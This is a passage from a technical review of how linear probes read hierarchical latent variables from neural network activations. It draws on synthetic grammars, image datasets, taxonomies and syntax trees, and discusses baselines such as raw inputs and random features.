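The only strong level-1 code appears at position 20 of layer 5, where the symbol above tokens 1–16 accounts for 31.5% of the variance and the symbol above tokens 17–20 for 27.6%. These are the two symbols that summarise the first 20 tokens. At position 24, the two symbols that summarise the context are also about equally strong, at 13% and 12%. But at position 16, the level-1 symbol reaches only 4.6%, even though it alone would be a sufficient summary. More training runs would show whether the peak at position 20 is systematic or an accident of this run.

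The root is a special case because token prediction can't teach a network which root symbol produced a sentence. Korchinski and colleagues point out that all 256 top-level pairs are equally likely, so the sentences contain no information about how the grammar assigns these pairs to root symbols. Shuffling the assignment would leave every sentence as likely as before. A network can learn which top-level pairs occur, but token prediction doesn't train it to group them by root. This network also never receives token 32 as input. The 2.2% for the strongest root code is therefore not evidence of poor training.

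A different training task can make coarse symbols learnable from far fewer sentences. In data2vec, which Korchinski and colleagues studied, a network receives a partly masked sentence and predicts the activations that a slowly updated copy of itself produces from the whole sentence. Once the copy represents the parents, the network has to predict them too, and correlations between parents are stronger than those between a parent and a token. The required number of sentences then scales as $vm^3$ at every level below the root. For Cagnetta and Acevedo's grammar, that is about 16,000 sentences instead of 8.4 million to learn the symbols that each span 16 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

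Korchinski and colleagues confirmed the scaling in experiments on a four-level grammar with 16 symbols. They also measured whether the network gave similar vectors to sentences that differed only in their choice of synonyms. This similarity appeared at about the same amount of data for all three hidden levels below the root. A low probe score for a coarse latent can therefore reflect the training task or the amount of data as much as the architecture.

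### Learning stages and varying trees

A network that learns the levels in order should improve in steps. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the loss on the last token did fall in steps, with plateaus between them. Each plateau matched the best possible loss for a network that knows the rules only up to a certain height above the tokens. The two researchers also compared activations at different positions in layer 4. As each plateau ended, activations became similar over longer distances, first between neighbours, then between positions up to three tokens apart, then up to seven. We would expect this if the network had just started to represent a coarser symbol at all the positions it spans.

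Parley tested the connection between stages and latents more directly by probing for particular symbols at each stage. He used the version of the RHM in which symbols expand into two or three others, so the network has to determine where each span begins. Suppose a sentence contains the tokens a, b, c, and the grammar allows the three together as the expansion of one symbol. In his grammar there is a one in four chance that b and c are also a valid pair, in which case a may belong to a different symbol.

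The standard method for such grammars is the *inside–outside algorithm*. Its inside pass works upwards from the tokens and calculates, for every stretch of the sentence and every symbol, how likely that symbol is to produce that stretch. This produces many false candidates. The outside pass then works downwards and uses the rest of the sentence to eliminate them. The algorithm gives the best possible prediction of the masked last token.

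Parley's grammar has three levels below the root and eight symbols per level. Its sentences have 8 to 27 tokens and 1,872 possible tree shapes. Parley trained GPT-2-style transformers to predict only the last token of each sentence, and tested them on sentences in which every symbol expands into three. Only about one in 8,000 training sentences has this shape, so a network can hardly succeed by memorising it.

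He then fitted linear classifiers (probes) for three latents, with a separate probe for every layer at one checkpoint per learning stage. Two of the latents are at level 2 and cover tokens 22–24 and 19–21. The third is at level 1 and covers tokens 1–9. He trained each probe on 32,768 sentences, using the vector at the last token of the latent's span. The last column below converts his approximate formulas for the loss into an equivalent number of equally likely tokens.

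| Stage | What the network has worked out | Latent that becomes readable | Candidates for last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | The last few tokens, but not whether they form a pair or a triple | None of the three | 3.4 |
| 1b | The sentence ends in a triple | Tokens 22–24 | 2.0 |
| 2 | The rules for the last nine tokens | Tokens 19–21 | 1.4 |
| 3 | The rules for the whole sentence | Tokens 1–9 | 1.3 |

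Stage 1b shows that a latent can be useful for reasons other than its value. Once the network recognises tokens 22–24 as a complete triple, it can conclude that a new group starts at token 25, which resolves the ambiguity about the ending and reduces the number of candidates from 3.4 to 2. The identity of the symbol above tokens 22–24 helps only from stage 2, when the network also recognises the symbol before it. The coarsest of the three latents appears last and again brings the smallest improvement.

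In both six-layer and twelve-layer networks, probe accuracy for the level-1 latent rises until about the middle layer and then stays level. Parley also fitted probes for the last token, at the position where the network predicts it. Their accuracy keeps rising throughout the second half of the network. He interprets the first half as the inside pass, which builds up the symbols, and the second half as the outside pass, which uses them to refine the prediction.

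In a three-layer network trained only on the fixed three-way tree, which has three levels, each layer by contrast matches one stage of learning. A probe on layer 1 predicts the last token as well as the network could at the first stage, and probes on layers 2 and 3 match the second and third stages. So one level per layer seems to be a feature of fixed trees, where the positions to combine are always the same. On varying trees, Parley couldn't get a three-layer network to reach the best possible loss, even with wider vectors and about ten million training steps. He conjectures that varying trees need at least four layers.

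Coarse latents remain readable to the last layer in Parley's networks, while many of the codes in Cagnetta and Acevedo's network fade, probably because the training tasks differ. Cagnetta and Acevedo's network has to predict the next token at every position, so each position's vector must eventually encode a prediction in place of some of its earlier content. Parley's networks make a prediction only at the final position, so training doesn't push them to overwrite the symbol stored at position 9, and residual connections carry it forward by default. The faded codes may still be readable too, since a probe doesn't need them to account for much variance.

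### How large is the gain over the input?

The percolation experiment compared the activations with the full raw input. The nearest equivalent in the work on grammars is usually the embedding layer, which is a different baseline.

The embedding at each position contains only that position's token. Cagnetta and Acevedo's codes for layer 0 therefore contain only the current token. Parley also counts the embedding as layer 0, and a probe at position 9 of that layer can't use tokens 1–8. If we used that probe as the baseline for the latent above tokens 1–9, the gain would include the benefit of bringing nine tokens together in one place as well as the benefit of computing the symbol. Only a baseline probe on all the one-hot tokens at once would isolate the second benefit. None of these projects' main results include one, so the gain over the input can only be inferred.

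For Cagnetta and Acevedo's grammar, we can roughly infer how scores from activations compare with scores from inputs. The input scores below are the averages over random rules from the previous section. At level 2, Cagnetta and Acevedo report that a probe on layer 3 reads the symbol above tokens 1–8 almost perfectly. At levels 3 and 4, codes that explain 98–99% of the variance should also give scores close to 1, unless they represent the 32 symbols in very few directions.

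| Level | Tokens below | $R^2$ on raw tokens (estimate) | Best $R^2$ on activations | Inferred gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.24 | close to 1 | about 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.06 | close to 1 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.01 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.004 | unknown | unknown |
| 0 | 32 | 0.001 | unknown | unknown |

From level 4 to level 2, the gain increases as the latents get coarser, which is the opposite of the trend in the percolation data. Latents at all three levels are about equally easy to read from the activations, so the increase comes almost entirely from coarser latents being much harder to read from the tokens.

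The same estimate for Parley's three-way sentences gives an input $R^2$ of about 0.17 for the latents above three tokens and 0.03 for those above nine. We can't subtract these numbers from his probe results because he measures accuracy rather than $R^2$. Still, these low values suggest that the raw tokens would have been a weak baseline, especially for the coarser latents.

The gain may stop increasing above level 2. Even if some position in Cagnetta and Acevedo's network held perfect, separate codes for both of the root's children, a linear probe would recover only about a quarter of the root's variance from them, for the same reason that it recovers only a quarter of a parent's variance from its two tokens. To do better, the network would have to combine the two children nonlinearly in a way that separates the root symbols, and token prediction doesn't reward that. A network trained to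 classify sentences by their root would have to separate those symbols. Training both kinds of network on the same grammar, then probing both networks and the full one-hot input at all five hidden levels, would show how much the gain for coarse latents depends on the task.

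## Do images and language show the same pattern?

The latent tree behind photographs or English text is unknown, so researchers substitute people's labels for images, an existing taxonomy of places or animals, or a linguist's analysis of each sentence. A low score is ambiguous, because the substitute might not match the real structure of the data. The experiments below also cover only part of the comparison that Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson could make on synthetic data. The image experiments include a probe on the raw pixels, but their labels don't form a tree. No probe in the language experiments reads the full raw input, although those experiments do have trees.

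### Brightness and class in photographs

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, tested whether networks trained only to classify images also make other properties linearly readable, as their theorem predicts for data of a particular form. For photographs they used ImageNet-X, a dataset in which people labeled properties of each image. They fitted linear classifiers for 17 yes-or-no properties to the pixels and to the second-to-last layer of trained and untrained copies of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They balanced the yes and no answers, so guessing scores 50%.

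Probes on trained networks usually did significantly better than guessing. But some properties, notably whether an image is darker or brighter, were also readable from pixels or untrained networks. Brightness is roughly the average of an image's pixel values, which is a weighted sum, so a linear probe can compute it from the pixels. Brightness is coarse in the compositional sense because it affects the whole image, but unlike the root of a grammar, it affects every pixel directly.

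Probes on the trained networks also read the image's class well, though "class" here means only which of two groups the image falls in. Reizinger and colleagues put the first 500 of ImageNet's thousand classes in one group and the last 500 in the other. In the usual numbering, the first 398 classes are animals, so this is roughly a split between animals and everything else. The other 102 classes in the first group are objects from "abacus" to "cleaver", which are there only because their names come early in the alphabet. A probe that could only tell animals from everything else would be right about 90% of the time.

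Even so, a high score wouldn't show that the network represents animals as a group. Training forces the second-to-last layer to keep a thousand classes apart. If each class forms a tight cluster, a linear classifier can probably separate any 500 of them from the rest, even 500 chosen at random. A result by Thomas Cover implies that a linear classifier can make nearly all such splits of randomly placed points when there are fewer points than twice the number of dimensions. A thousand points is below that limit for both the vision transformer, whose vectors have 768 entries, and the ResNet, whose vectors have 2,048. A network that learns fine classes may therefore make nearly any coarser grouping linearly readable without learning the grouping itself. Random groupings of the classes would be a useful control, as would testing the probe on classes left out of its fit.

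ImageNet would suit a proper comparison across levels, because its classes come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. A researcher could probe the same photographs for animal, then dog, then terrier, and at each level compare the results from the raw pixels, an untrained network's activations and a trained network's activations.

Reizinger and colleagues also used artificial images whose true latents are known, and for these they report the pixel scores as numbers. They trained networks only to recognise the object's category, then used linear probes to predict other latents. The scores in the table are correlations between the predicted and true values.

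| Images | Latent | Pixels | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| dSprites | Scale | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Shapes 3D | Object size | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D | Azimuth | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| smallNORB | Elevation | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The convolutional network's gain over the pixels is 0.13 for horizontal position in dSprites and 0.86 for azimuth in Shapes 3D, after squaring the correlations to make them comparable to $R^2$. The two latents look about equally readable from the network, so the gains differ mainly because position is easier to read from the pixels. The images in dSprites show a white shape on a black background, so a probe can estimate the shape's position with weights that increase from left to right. As in the synthetic trees, the average input shifts with the latent.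 Shapes 3D also varies the colours of the object, floor and walls, which probably makes azimuth hard to estimate from a weighted sum of pixels.

None of these latents is the parent of another, so the table can't show whether the gain is larger for coarse latents. It does show that latents with similar activation scores can have very different input scores. The comparison doesn't include untrained networks, so some of the gain may come from the architecture.

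### A taxonomy of places, people and animals

Language models have to learn taxonomies that the raw text barely reveals. For example, the letters of "Osaka" don't indicate that it is in Asia. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) uses taxonomies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics as stand-ins for latent variables. The location taxonomy has five branches at level 1, 22 regions at level 2, 263 entries at level 3 and almost 28,000 at level 4.

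Their method approximates how a language model gets from a child to its parent, such as from Japan to Eastern Asia, by a linear map from the child's activations to the parent's. They estimate the map from only eight examples and invert it to get a direction for every possible parent. They then choose the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's activations.

The maps for locations were fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa, where a lookup table of European countries would not help. The method can handle new parents because it computes each parent's direction from the activations for that parent's name.

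| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of child vectors | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Sakata and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

The first row is a baseline that Sakata and colleagues call "input averaging". Despite its name, it averages the model's activations, not the raw inputs, for all the children of a parent. The linear classifier also reads activations, and it was fitted on some of the test data because it can't otherwise predict unfamiliar parents. The table therefore compares three ways to read the same activation vectors.

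For most place names, a probe on the tokens of the name would probably do little better than guessing at any level. If so, almost all of the model's score would be gain over the input, for coarse and fine levels alike. But some names contain clues to their category. A probe could learn that "Airlines" or "University" identifies a type of organisation, and that many animals whose names end in "fish" are fish. Organisations have the highest accuracy in the table, so a token baseline would be most informative there.

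The accuracies are averages over levels, so they don't show whether coarse parents are easier to read. Sakata and colleagues also plot the accuracy at each level, corrected for chance, but the levels still aren't quite comparable because the method reads a different word at each one. For example, it predicts Japan from "Osaka" at the fine end and Asia from "Eastern Asia" at the coarse end. Probing the activations for "Osaka" for its country, region and continent would be closer to the synthetic experiments. Individual examples include mistakes at both ends. The method put the Chinese city of Leping in India but got its region and continent right. For dolphins, it found the order, Cetacea, but then predicted fish instead of mammal.

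The data also contains only relations that the model identified correctly in a multiple-choice test. This filter is sensible for studying how a model stores information, but it could distort a comparison between levels if the model is much more accurate on one level than another. For Llama 3.1 8B, the filter removed nearly half of the organism categories at level 2 but only about a sixth of those at level 3.

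Accuracy peaked when Sakata and colleagues limited the inverted maps to about 150–250 dimensions, in models whose vectors have 3,072 to 5,120 entries. The relevant subspace depends on the domain. Maps learned from one domain often still identified the right parents in another, but the subspaces overlapped less, and changing the activations along directions learned from the first domain often failed to change the model's answer in the second. A probe for coarse categories of animals may therefore work on companies without having found a "coarseness" direction that the model uses for both.

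Sakata and colleagues also found that the parents' directions cluster first by branch, such as Africa or Asia, and often separate by level within each branch. This suggests that the coarse branches account for much of the variation. To compare domains, they measured the difference in shape between point clouds. The distance averaged 1.88 between two taxonomies and 4.87 between a taxonomy and nouns from ordinary text. But the taxonomy clouds consist of averaged directions that have passed through a linear map, while the clouds for ordinary nouns consist of the model's activations. Some of the difference could come from this processing rather than from hierarchy.

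### Depth in the tree or position in the text?

Researchers can also train a probe to predict the level itself. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave language models a drawing of a small binary tree with randomly numbered nodes. The models had to list the shortest path from one node to another and, in half of the examples, continue to a third. Dawes and colleagues reduced the activations for each node in the answer to ten principal components. One linear probe predicts the node's depth below the root. Another maps the activations to a space of at most five dimensions, where the distance between two nodes should match the number of edges between them in the tree.

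In the best layer of each model, the correlation between predicted and true depth was between 0.21 and 0.42, so the depth probe explained roughly 4–17% of the variance. The distance probe was more accurate on reasoning models that solved more of the problems. Its mean squared error was 1.23 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters that solved 23% of them, and 0.40 for one with 14 billion that solved 89%. Both probes beat a baseline that shuffles the nodes of the true tree. This rules out overfitting as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show whether the tree is easier to read from the activations than from the raw input.

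The omission matters because the positions of nodes in the answer reveal much of the tree's structure. A shortest path never visits a node twice, so two nodes three places apart in a correct path are also three edges apart in the tree. In examples with only one path to find, a probe could therefore predict every distance perfectly by counting places. When the model has to continue to a third node, the route can double back, but counting still works within each of its two parts.

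A weaker version of the same shortcut works for depth, since many paths go up towards the root and then down again. We worked out the average depth at each place in a correct answer for trees with two levels below the root, which make up 917 of the 1,000 examples. Predicting this average gives a correlation of about 0.37, close to the top of the range for the probes. The shortcut might also explain why the distance probe worked on deeper trees than it was fitted on, and why both probes did better when the model's answer was correct, since wrong answers don't have to follow the edges of the tree. An easy check would be to score the distance probe only on pairs for which counting gives the wrong distance, such as two visits to the same node.

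Dawes and colleagues also tried the probes on solutions to school maths problems, using another language model to judge which steps depended on which. Depth was easier to read there, with best correlations of 0.49 and 0.52 in the two models tested. But later steps in a calculation usually build on earlier ones, so a step's position could again predict much of its depth.

The distance between words causes a similar problem in real sentences. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) used dependency trees, which attach each word to another word, its head. In "The mouse by the cat moves", for example, "mouse" attaches to "moves". They trained a structural probe on about 12,000 parsed English sentences. The probe multiplies the activations by a matrix so that the squared distance between two words' transformed activations approximates the number of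 links between the words in the tree. The predicted tree is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance, and accuracy is the share of true links it contains.

Accuracy was lower for links whose heads were further from the root. At depth 10, it was about the same as the accuracy obtained from distances between untransformed activations. This looks like an advantage for coarse structure, since links near the root usually join larger parts of the sentence, but accuracy also fell as the distance between the two linked words increased. In simple sentences with adverbs between the subject and verb, a distance of three words reduced accuracy by about 0.4.

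Specially constructed sentences help to separate the effects of depth and distance. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the coarsest link, from "mouse" to "moves", covers almost the whole sentence, while "fox" and "protects" are neighbours. In such sentences, the deeper links are easier to read, which reverses the pattern in ordinary text. Depth still matters when distance is constant, because the probe found the link between the innermost subject and verb, which are always neighbours, less often when more clauses surrounded it. Distance seems to matter more than depth, so a plot of accuracy against depth on natural text mixes the two effects.

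The untransformed activations are a baseline for the probe's matrix, so they don't show how much of this structure the network adds. Diego-Simón and colleagues also predict trees from the words' positions alone, plus some random noise, and their probes do far better than this position baseline. That baseline leaves out the words, so it is only part of a raw-input comparison. A probe that also had the words could learn that "the" usually attaches to a noun just after it. Fitting the structural probe to one-hot words and positions would show whether its accuracy falls as fast with depth in the tree as it does on activations. If so, the network's gain would be no larger near the root than further down.

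### Features that stay active

Cagnetta and Acevedo study real text with a different method, which needs no parse tree or taxonomy. If a latent governs a long stretch of text and the network keeps representing it throughout, activations at distant positions should resemble each other. They measure this resemblance by the *autocorrelation*, the average dot product between the activations at two positions, after centring and scaling. They can also calculate it for one-hot tokens, where it is the probability that the two tokens match minus the probability expected by chance. Unlike the probing studies of language, this method therefore applies the same measure to activations and raw inputs, though it measures persistence rather than readability.

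To find out what persists, they used sparse autoencoder features from five language models with between 160 million and 9 billion parameters. For each feature, they calculated the average number of consecutive tokens it stayed active. The median of these averages increased with layer depth in all five models, although it tended to level off or drop slightly in the last quarter of the layers. Layers with more persistent features also had higher total autocorrelation.

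A feature that is active on most tokens will have long runs by chance, so Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the positions within each text, which keeps the frequencies but destroys the order. Most of the increase in persistence across layers then disappeared, so frequency can't explain it. They also subtracted each text's average activation, which removes anything constant throughout the text. The autocorrelation then levelled off in the second half of the network instead of continuing to rise.

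To test whether persistent features account for the autocorrelation, they selected some of the longest runs of the most persistent features in the deepest layer with an available autoencoder. For each run, they removed the feature's direction from the activations at every token except the last, then recalculated the average dot product with the last token. The table gives the range of results across the five models and two text collections.

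| Removed from the activations | Fall in autocorrelation |
|---|---|
| One persistent feature | 3–13% |
| That feature and the two most persistent others active with it | 4–24% |
| All active features | 44–68% |
| One active feature that doesn't persist | 0–0.7% |

The control in the last row shows that the effect depends on which active features are removed. Some autocorrelation remains even after all of them are removed, partly because the autoencoders don't reproduce the activations perfectly. The test confirms that these features contribute to the similarity between positions, but it doesn't test whether they are coarse. The contribution is almost guaranteed if a feature adds the same direction at both positions.

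In real text, Cagnetta and Acevedo have to infer how many tokens a latent governs from how long a feature stays active, which is only indirect evidence. A network might keep a fine detail, such as a character's name, active for a long time because it helps with later predictions. It might also represent a coarse latent only where doing so helps with the next prediction. In the synthetic network, for instance, the symbol above the first 16 tokens had a strong code at only one position.

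A long run of activity also suggests, at best, that a feature is coarse in the compositional sense. It doesn't show how broad a category the feature represents, since a feature for birds and a feature for sparrows could stay active equally long in an article about sparrows. A direct check would be to train a sparse autoencoder on the network that learned the synthetic grammar, because every feature could then be compared with the true symbols and the stretches of text they govern.

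## Can a high probe score arise without learned structure?

Yes, a layer with random weights and enough units can make a latent linearly readable. A probe can also score well on one latent because the activations encode another. In grammar-like data, random weights can easily produce a perfect score at the finest hidden level, but probably not two levels above it.

### Random features

A linear probe on the two raw bits scores 0 on exclusive-or, and two well-chosen hidden units raise the score to 1. Random units would also work if there were a few more of them, because they would usually map the four possible inputs to vectors that do not all lie in one plane. A linear probe can then assign the four inputs any values, including those of exclusive-or.

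Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove a general version, building on work by Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht from 2007. Let $\psi_\omega(x)$ be the output of a hidden unit with random weights $\omega$, and suppose that some weighted average over all such units equals the latent:

$$z(x)=\mathbb E_\omega\left[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\right].$$

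Now draw $d$ units at random and let the probe give unit $i$ the weight $\beta(\omega_i)/d$. Its prediction is an average of $d$ independent terms whose expected value is $z(x)$, so the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. If no unit's output is larger than $K$ and the root mean square of $\beta$ is at most $R$, then

$$d\ge\frac{kK^2R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

units are enough to read $k$ latents with a total squared error of at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. None of this involves training.

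$R$ is small for latents that vary smoothly with the input, such as the coarse latents in the percolation data. It is very large for latents that can change when a single token changes, such as the root of a Random Hierarchy Model sentence. Random features should therefore help most with coarse latents in the percolation data and with fine latents in the Random Hierarchy Model.

In Cagnetta and Acevedo's grammar, there are 32 possible first tokens and 256 possible first pairs, while the activation vector has 768 entries. With that many entries, even a random nonlinear layer normally makes every function of the prefix linearly readable, because it sends different prefixes to vectors in general position. Cagnetta and Acevedo say the vectors only need to be different, but that isn't quite enough. A layer that only added up one vector per token could produce 256 different vectors, but they would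 vary in just 62 dimensions. A probe would then recover about a quarter of the parent's variance, as it does from the raw tokens.

A perfect score for the first pair's parent at position 2 is therefore not evidence of learning. But by position 8 there are about 67 million possible prefixes. A linear probe on a vector with 768 entries can combine at most 768 independent functions of the prefix and a constant, so it is very unlikely to read the symbol above the first eight tokens from a random layer. Cagnetta and Acevedo's probe reads that symbol almost perfectly from layer 3, which is good evidence of learned structure even without an untrained network for comparison.

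A researcher could also tell the two apart at position 2 by fitting the probe on seven of each parent's eight pairs and testing it on the eighth. Ordinary held-out sentences don't help, because they begin with the same 256 pairs as the training sentences. Nothing makes a random layer place the eighth pair near its synonyms, so the probe should do little better than it would on raw tokens. In layer 1 of the trained network, synonyms have almost the same vector at position 2, so the probe should still work.

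### Three more tests

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast two kinds of network that would both give a perfect probe score. The activations of the first are little more than a linear copy of the latents. The second has a large collection of nonlinear features, mostly unrelated to the latents, from which a probe can nevertheless assemble them. They call the first a *linear world model* and define it by

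$$f(x)=W\tilde z(x)+\mu+\varepsilon(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation vector, $\tilde z$ contains the latents after rescaling them to be uncorrelated with variance 1, and $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $\tilde z$. The variance of $\varepsilon$ must be at most $\sigma^2$ times the variance of $W\tilde z$, for some small $\sigma^2$.

The ordinary probe score, which they call the forward $R^2$, can't distinguish the two, so they add three tests. *Reverse predictivity* predicts the activations from the latents:

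$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\lVert f(x)-W_{\mathrm{rev}}z(x)-\mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert f(x)-\mathbb E f\rVert^2}.$$

The reverse $R^2$ is the share of the activations' variance that is linear in the latents. Suppose that $k$ uncorrelated latents, each with variance 1, each have their own entry in the activation vector, and that the other $M$ entries are unrelated to the latents and have variance $s^2$ each. The forward $R^2$ is then 1, but the reverse $R^2$ is $k/(k+s^2M)$. With one latent and nine unrelated entries of the same variance, the reverse $R^2$ is 0.1.

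Latents that vary in $r$ dimensions can't linearly explain more of the activations' variance than the $r$ largest principal components contain, so Kutluozen and colleagues also divide the reverse $R^2$ by this ceiling. Their second test, *spectral concentration*, measures whether the latents line up with the main directions of the activations. It rescales those $r$ components to equal variance and averages the fraction of each component's variance that the latents explain linearly. The third, *out-of-distribution transfer*, fits a probe under one condition and scores it under another, such as a different drawing style. Low scores on these tests count against a linear world model, but high scores don't prove that a network has one.

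They first tried the tests in a simulation. Two latents, drawn uniformly from a square, determined 256 random cosine functions, and these were the input to a small network. One version of the network kept its random weights. Two others learned to output the latents, one of them with weight decay, which penalises large weights. For the transfer test, the probe learned from points near the centre of the square and had to predict the latents of points further out. These are the results for networks with 1,024 units per layer:

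| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Spectral concentration | Transfer $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The random network's forward $R^2$ was close to 1 by a width of about 100. Its spectral concentration rose from 0.16 at width 4 to 0.71 at width 1,024, and its transfer score also approached that of the trained networks. So in wide networks, only reverse predictivity clearly distinguished random weights from trained ones.

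But the two trained networks also differ in reverse predictivity, although the latents can be read perfectly from both. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which penalizes large weights. A network needs large output weights to use a latent stored in a low-variance direction, so weight decay pushes latents into higher-variance directions. Reverse predictivity therefore depends on how a network was trained as well as on whether it learned the latents. Cagnetta and Acevedo used no weight decay, so their network had no such pressure to store its symbols in high-variance directions.

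The simulation's input was a set of random features, 256 cosines of two variables. A linear function of the latents explains 24.5% of the input's variance, which is close to the random network's reverse $R^2$, so the random network may have only preserved a linear relationship already present in the input. With that many features, a linear probe on the input would probably also score close to 1. If so, neither training nor random weights improved the probe's score over what the input alone gives.

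### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested vision models on four sets of artificial images. They created one of them, SVG-World, which shows four people and two animals in two drawing styles. For this set, they probed for the figures' 12 position coordinates. The table compares raw pixels, an untrained network and a pretrained one. The network is DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled images.

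| Images | Forward, pixels | Forward, untrained | Forward, pretrained | Reverse, pixels | Reverse, untrained | Reverse, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.995 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| dSprites | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Shapes 3D | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Pretraining improved the forward score on every set except Shapes 3D, but the probe did better on the pretrained network than on the pixels in only one of the four sets, MPI3D. This may be partly because even the shrunken images have 3,072 entries, while the activations have only 768. On SVG-World, the pretrained network scored 0.25 higher than the untrained network but 0.08 lower than the pixels. A comparison with an untrained network can't replace one with the raw input, because an untrained network can also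 make latents harder to read than they are in the input.

Kutluozen and colleagues obtained a score of 0.998 from pixels on Shapes 3D, which is hard to reconcile with the correlations of 0.21 for object size and 0.04 for azimuth that Reizinger and colleagues obtained from pixels. The 0.998 score combines these two latents with the colours, but such a high score would be unlikely if either latent were unreadable. The two studies may differ in image size, number of examples or penalty. The large gains for these two latents may therefore be due in large part to a weak probe on the input.

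Reverse scores can also be misleading. On SVG-World, pretraining raised them for all six vision transformers, from 0.02–0.03 to 0.17–0.26, but on the other three datasets the untrained DINOv3 scored higher than the pretrained one. Images in dSprites and Shapes 3D show a single object against a simple background, so a few latents account for much of the variation in the pixels. An untrained network can therefore get a high reverse score if its activations stay close to its input. Conversely, SVG-World positions could be read more accurately from larger DINOv3 models than from smaller ones, but the larger models had lower reverse scores.

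When probes were transferred between drawing styles, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. Pretrained DINOv3 therefore kept its advantage across styles, but CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, lost nearly all of its advantage, with a correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.31 for its untrained copy. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, the pretrained models reached 28–36% of their reverse-score ceiling and the untrained ones 7–11%.

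None of these image sets has a tree of latents. To use the tests on such a tree, a researcher would have to take one latent or one level at a time. The 63 nodes of Cagnetta and Acevedo's tree together vary in 1,953 dimensions, more than the activations have, so the ceiling for the whole tree is 1.

### Scores that come from other latents

If an activation vector encodes only the first token of a sentence, a probe for the parent of the first pair will still recover about 12% of the parent's variance, because the token and the parent are correlated. The joint regression that Cagnetta and Acevedo use to measure codes gives the parent a score of exactly zero in this case.

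This follows from the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. A node's coefficients in the joint regression are the same as those found by subtracting from the node whatever the other nodes predict linearly, then regressing the activations on the remainder. The first token is one of the other nodes, so the parent's remainder is uncorrelated with every function of that token.

This works because the parent in their grammar isn't a sum of separate functions of its children, so something is left after the subtraction. In a grammar with three rules per symbol and groups of four, each parent usually is such a sum, so nothing would be left and the joint regression couldn't distinguish parents from tokens.

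A taxonomy has the same problem, because the indicator for *bird* is the sum of the indicators for *sparrow*, *penguin* and the other birds. Coarse latents can also raise the scores of fine ones, even if all their values are independent random numbers. For example, a network might encode only which half of a balanced binary tree a point is in. The values of the four latents at level 2 vary in three independent directions, one of which is the difference between the halves, so a probe for these values will have an $R^2$ of 1/3 on average. Further down the tree, the average share of a level's variance that the level above explains approaches one half.

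For a taxonomy, a better method is to measure how much of the activations' variance lies between the groups at each level and subtract the amount at the level above, so that the same variance isn't counted twice. But this method can't show whether the network represents birds as a group or only the separate species.

A linear probe can read a latent that accounts for little of the variance. Cagnetta and Acevedo's probe reads the symbol above tokens 1–8 from layer 3 even at positions 13–15, where that symbol accounts for less than about 10% of the variance. If a symbol has its own directions in the activations, the probe only needs larger weights. Shrinking those directions by a factor of 100 would divide the symbol's variance by 10,000, but with enough data and no penalty on the weights, the probe's predictions would stay the same. A low-variance code can therefore be learned, and this one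 almost certainly was, because there are far too many different sentences up to these positions for a random layer to explain the score.

### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

The usual way to measure the effect of training is to fit the same probes to a copy of the network with fresh random weights, preferably several. A fixed penalty on the probe's weights distorts this comparison if the untrained activations vary much less than the trained ones, as they did in the vision models. With a fixed penalty, Kutluozen and colleagues found a forward $R^2$ on SVG-World of 0.33 for the untrained DINOv3 and 0.88 for the pretrained one. When they tuned the penalty separately, the scores were 0.66 and 0.91, reducing the apparent benefit of training by more than half.

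Another weakness of untrained transformers as a baseline is that their attention is nearly uniform over the context, as Cagnetta and Acevedo note. Each position therefore receives a blend of all the tokens so far, which makes it hard to read a symbol that depends on two particular neighbours. A random layer applied to the full one-hot sentence, with as many units as the activations have entries, would be a tougher comparison. An untrained baseline matters most for the percolation experiment, because its probes read up to 2,048 nonlinear functions of 100 coordinates.

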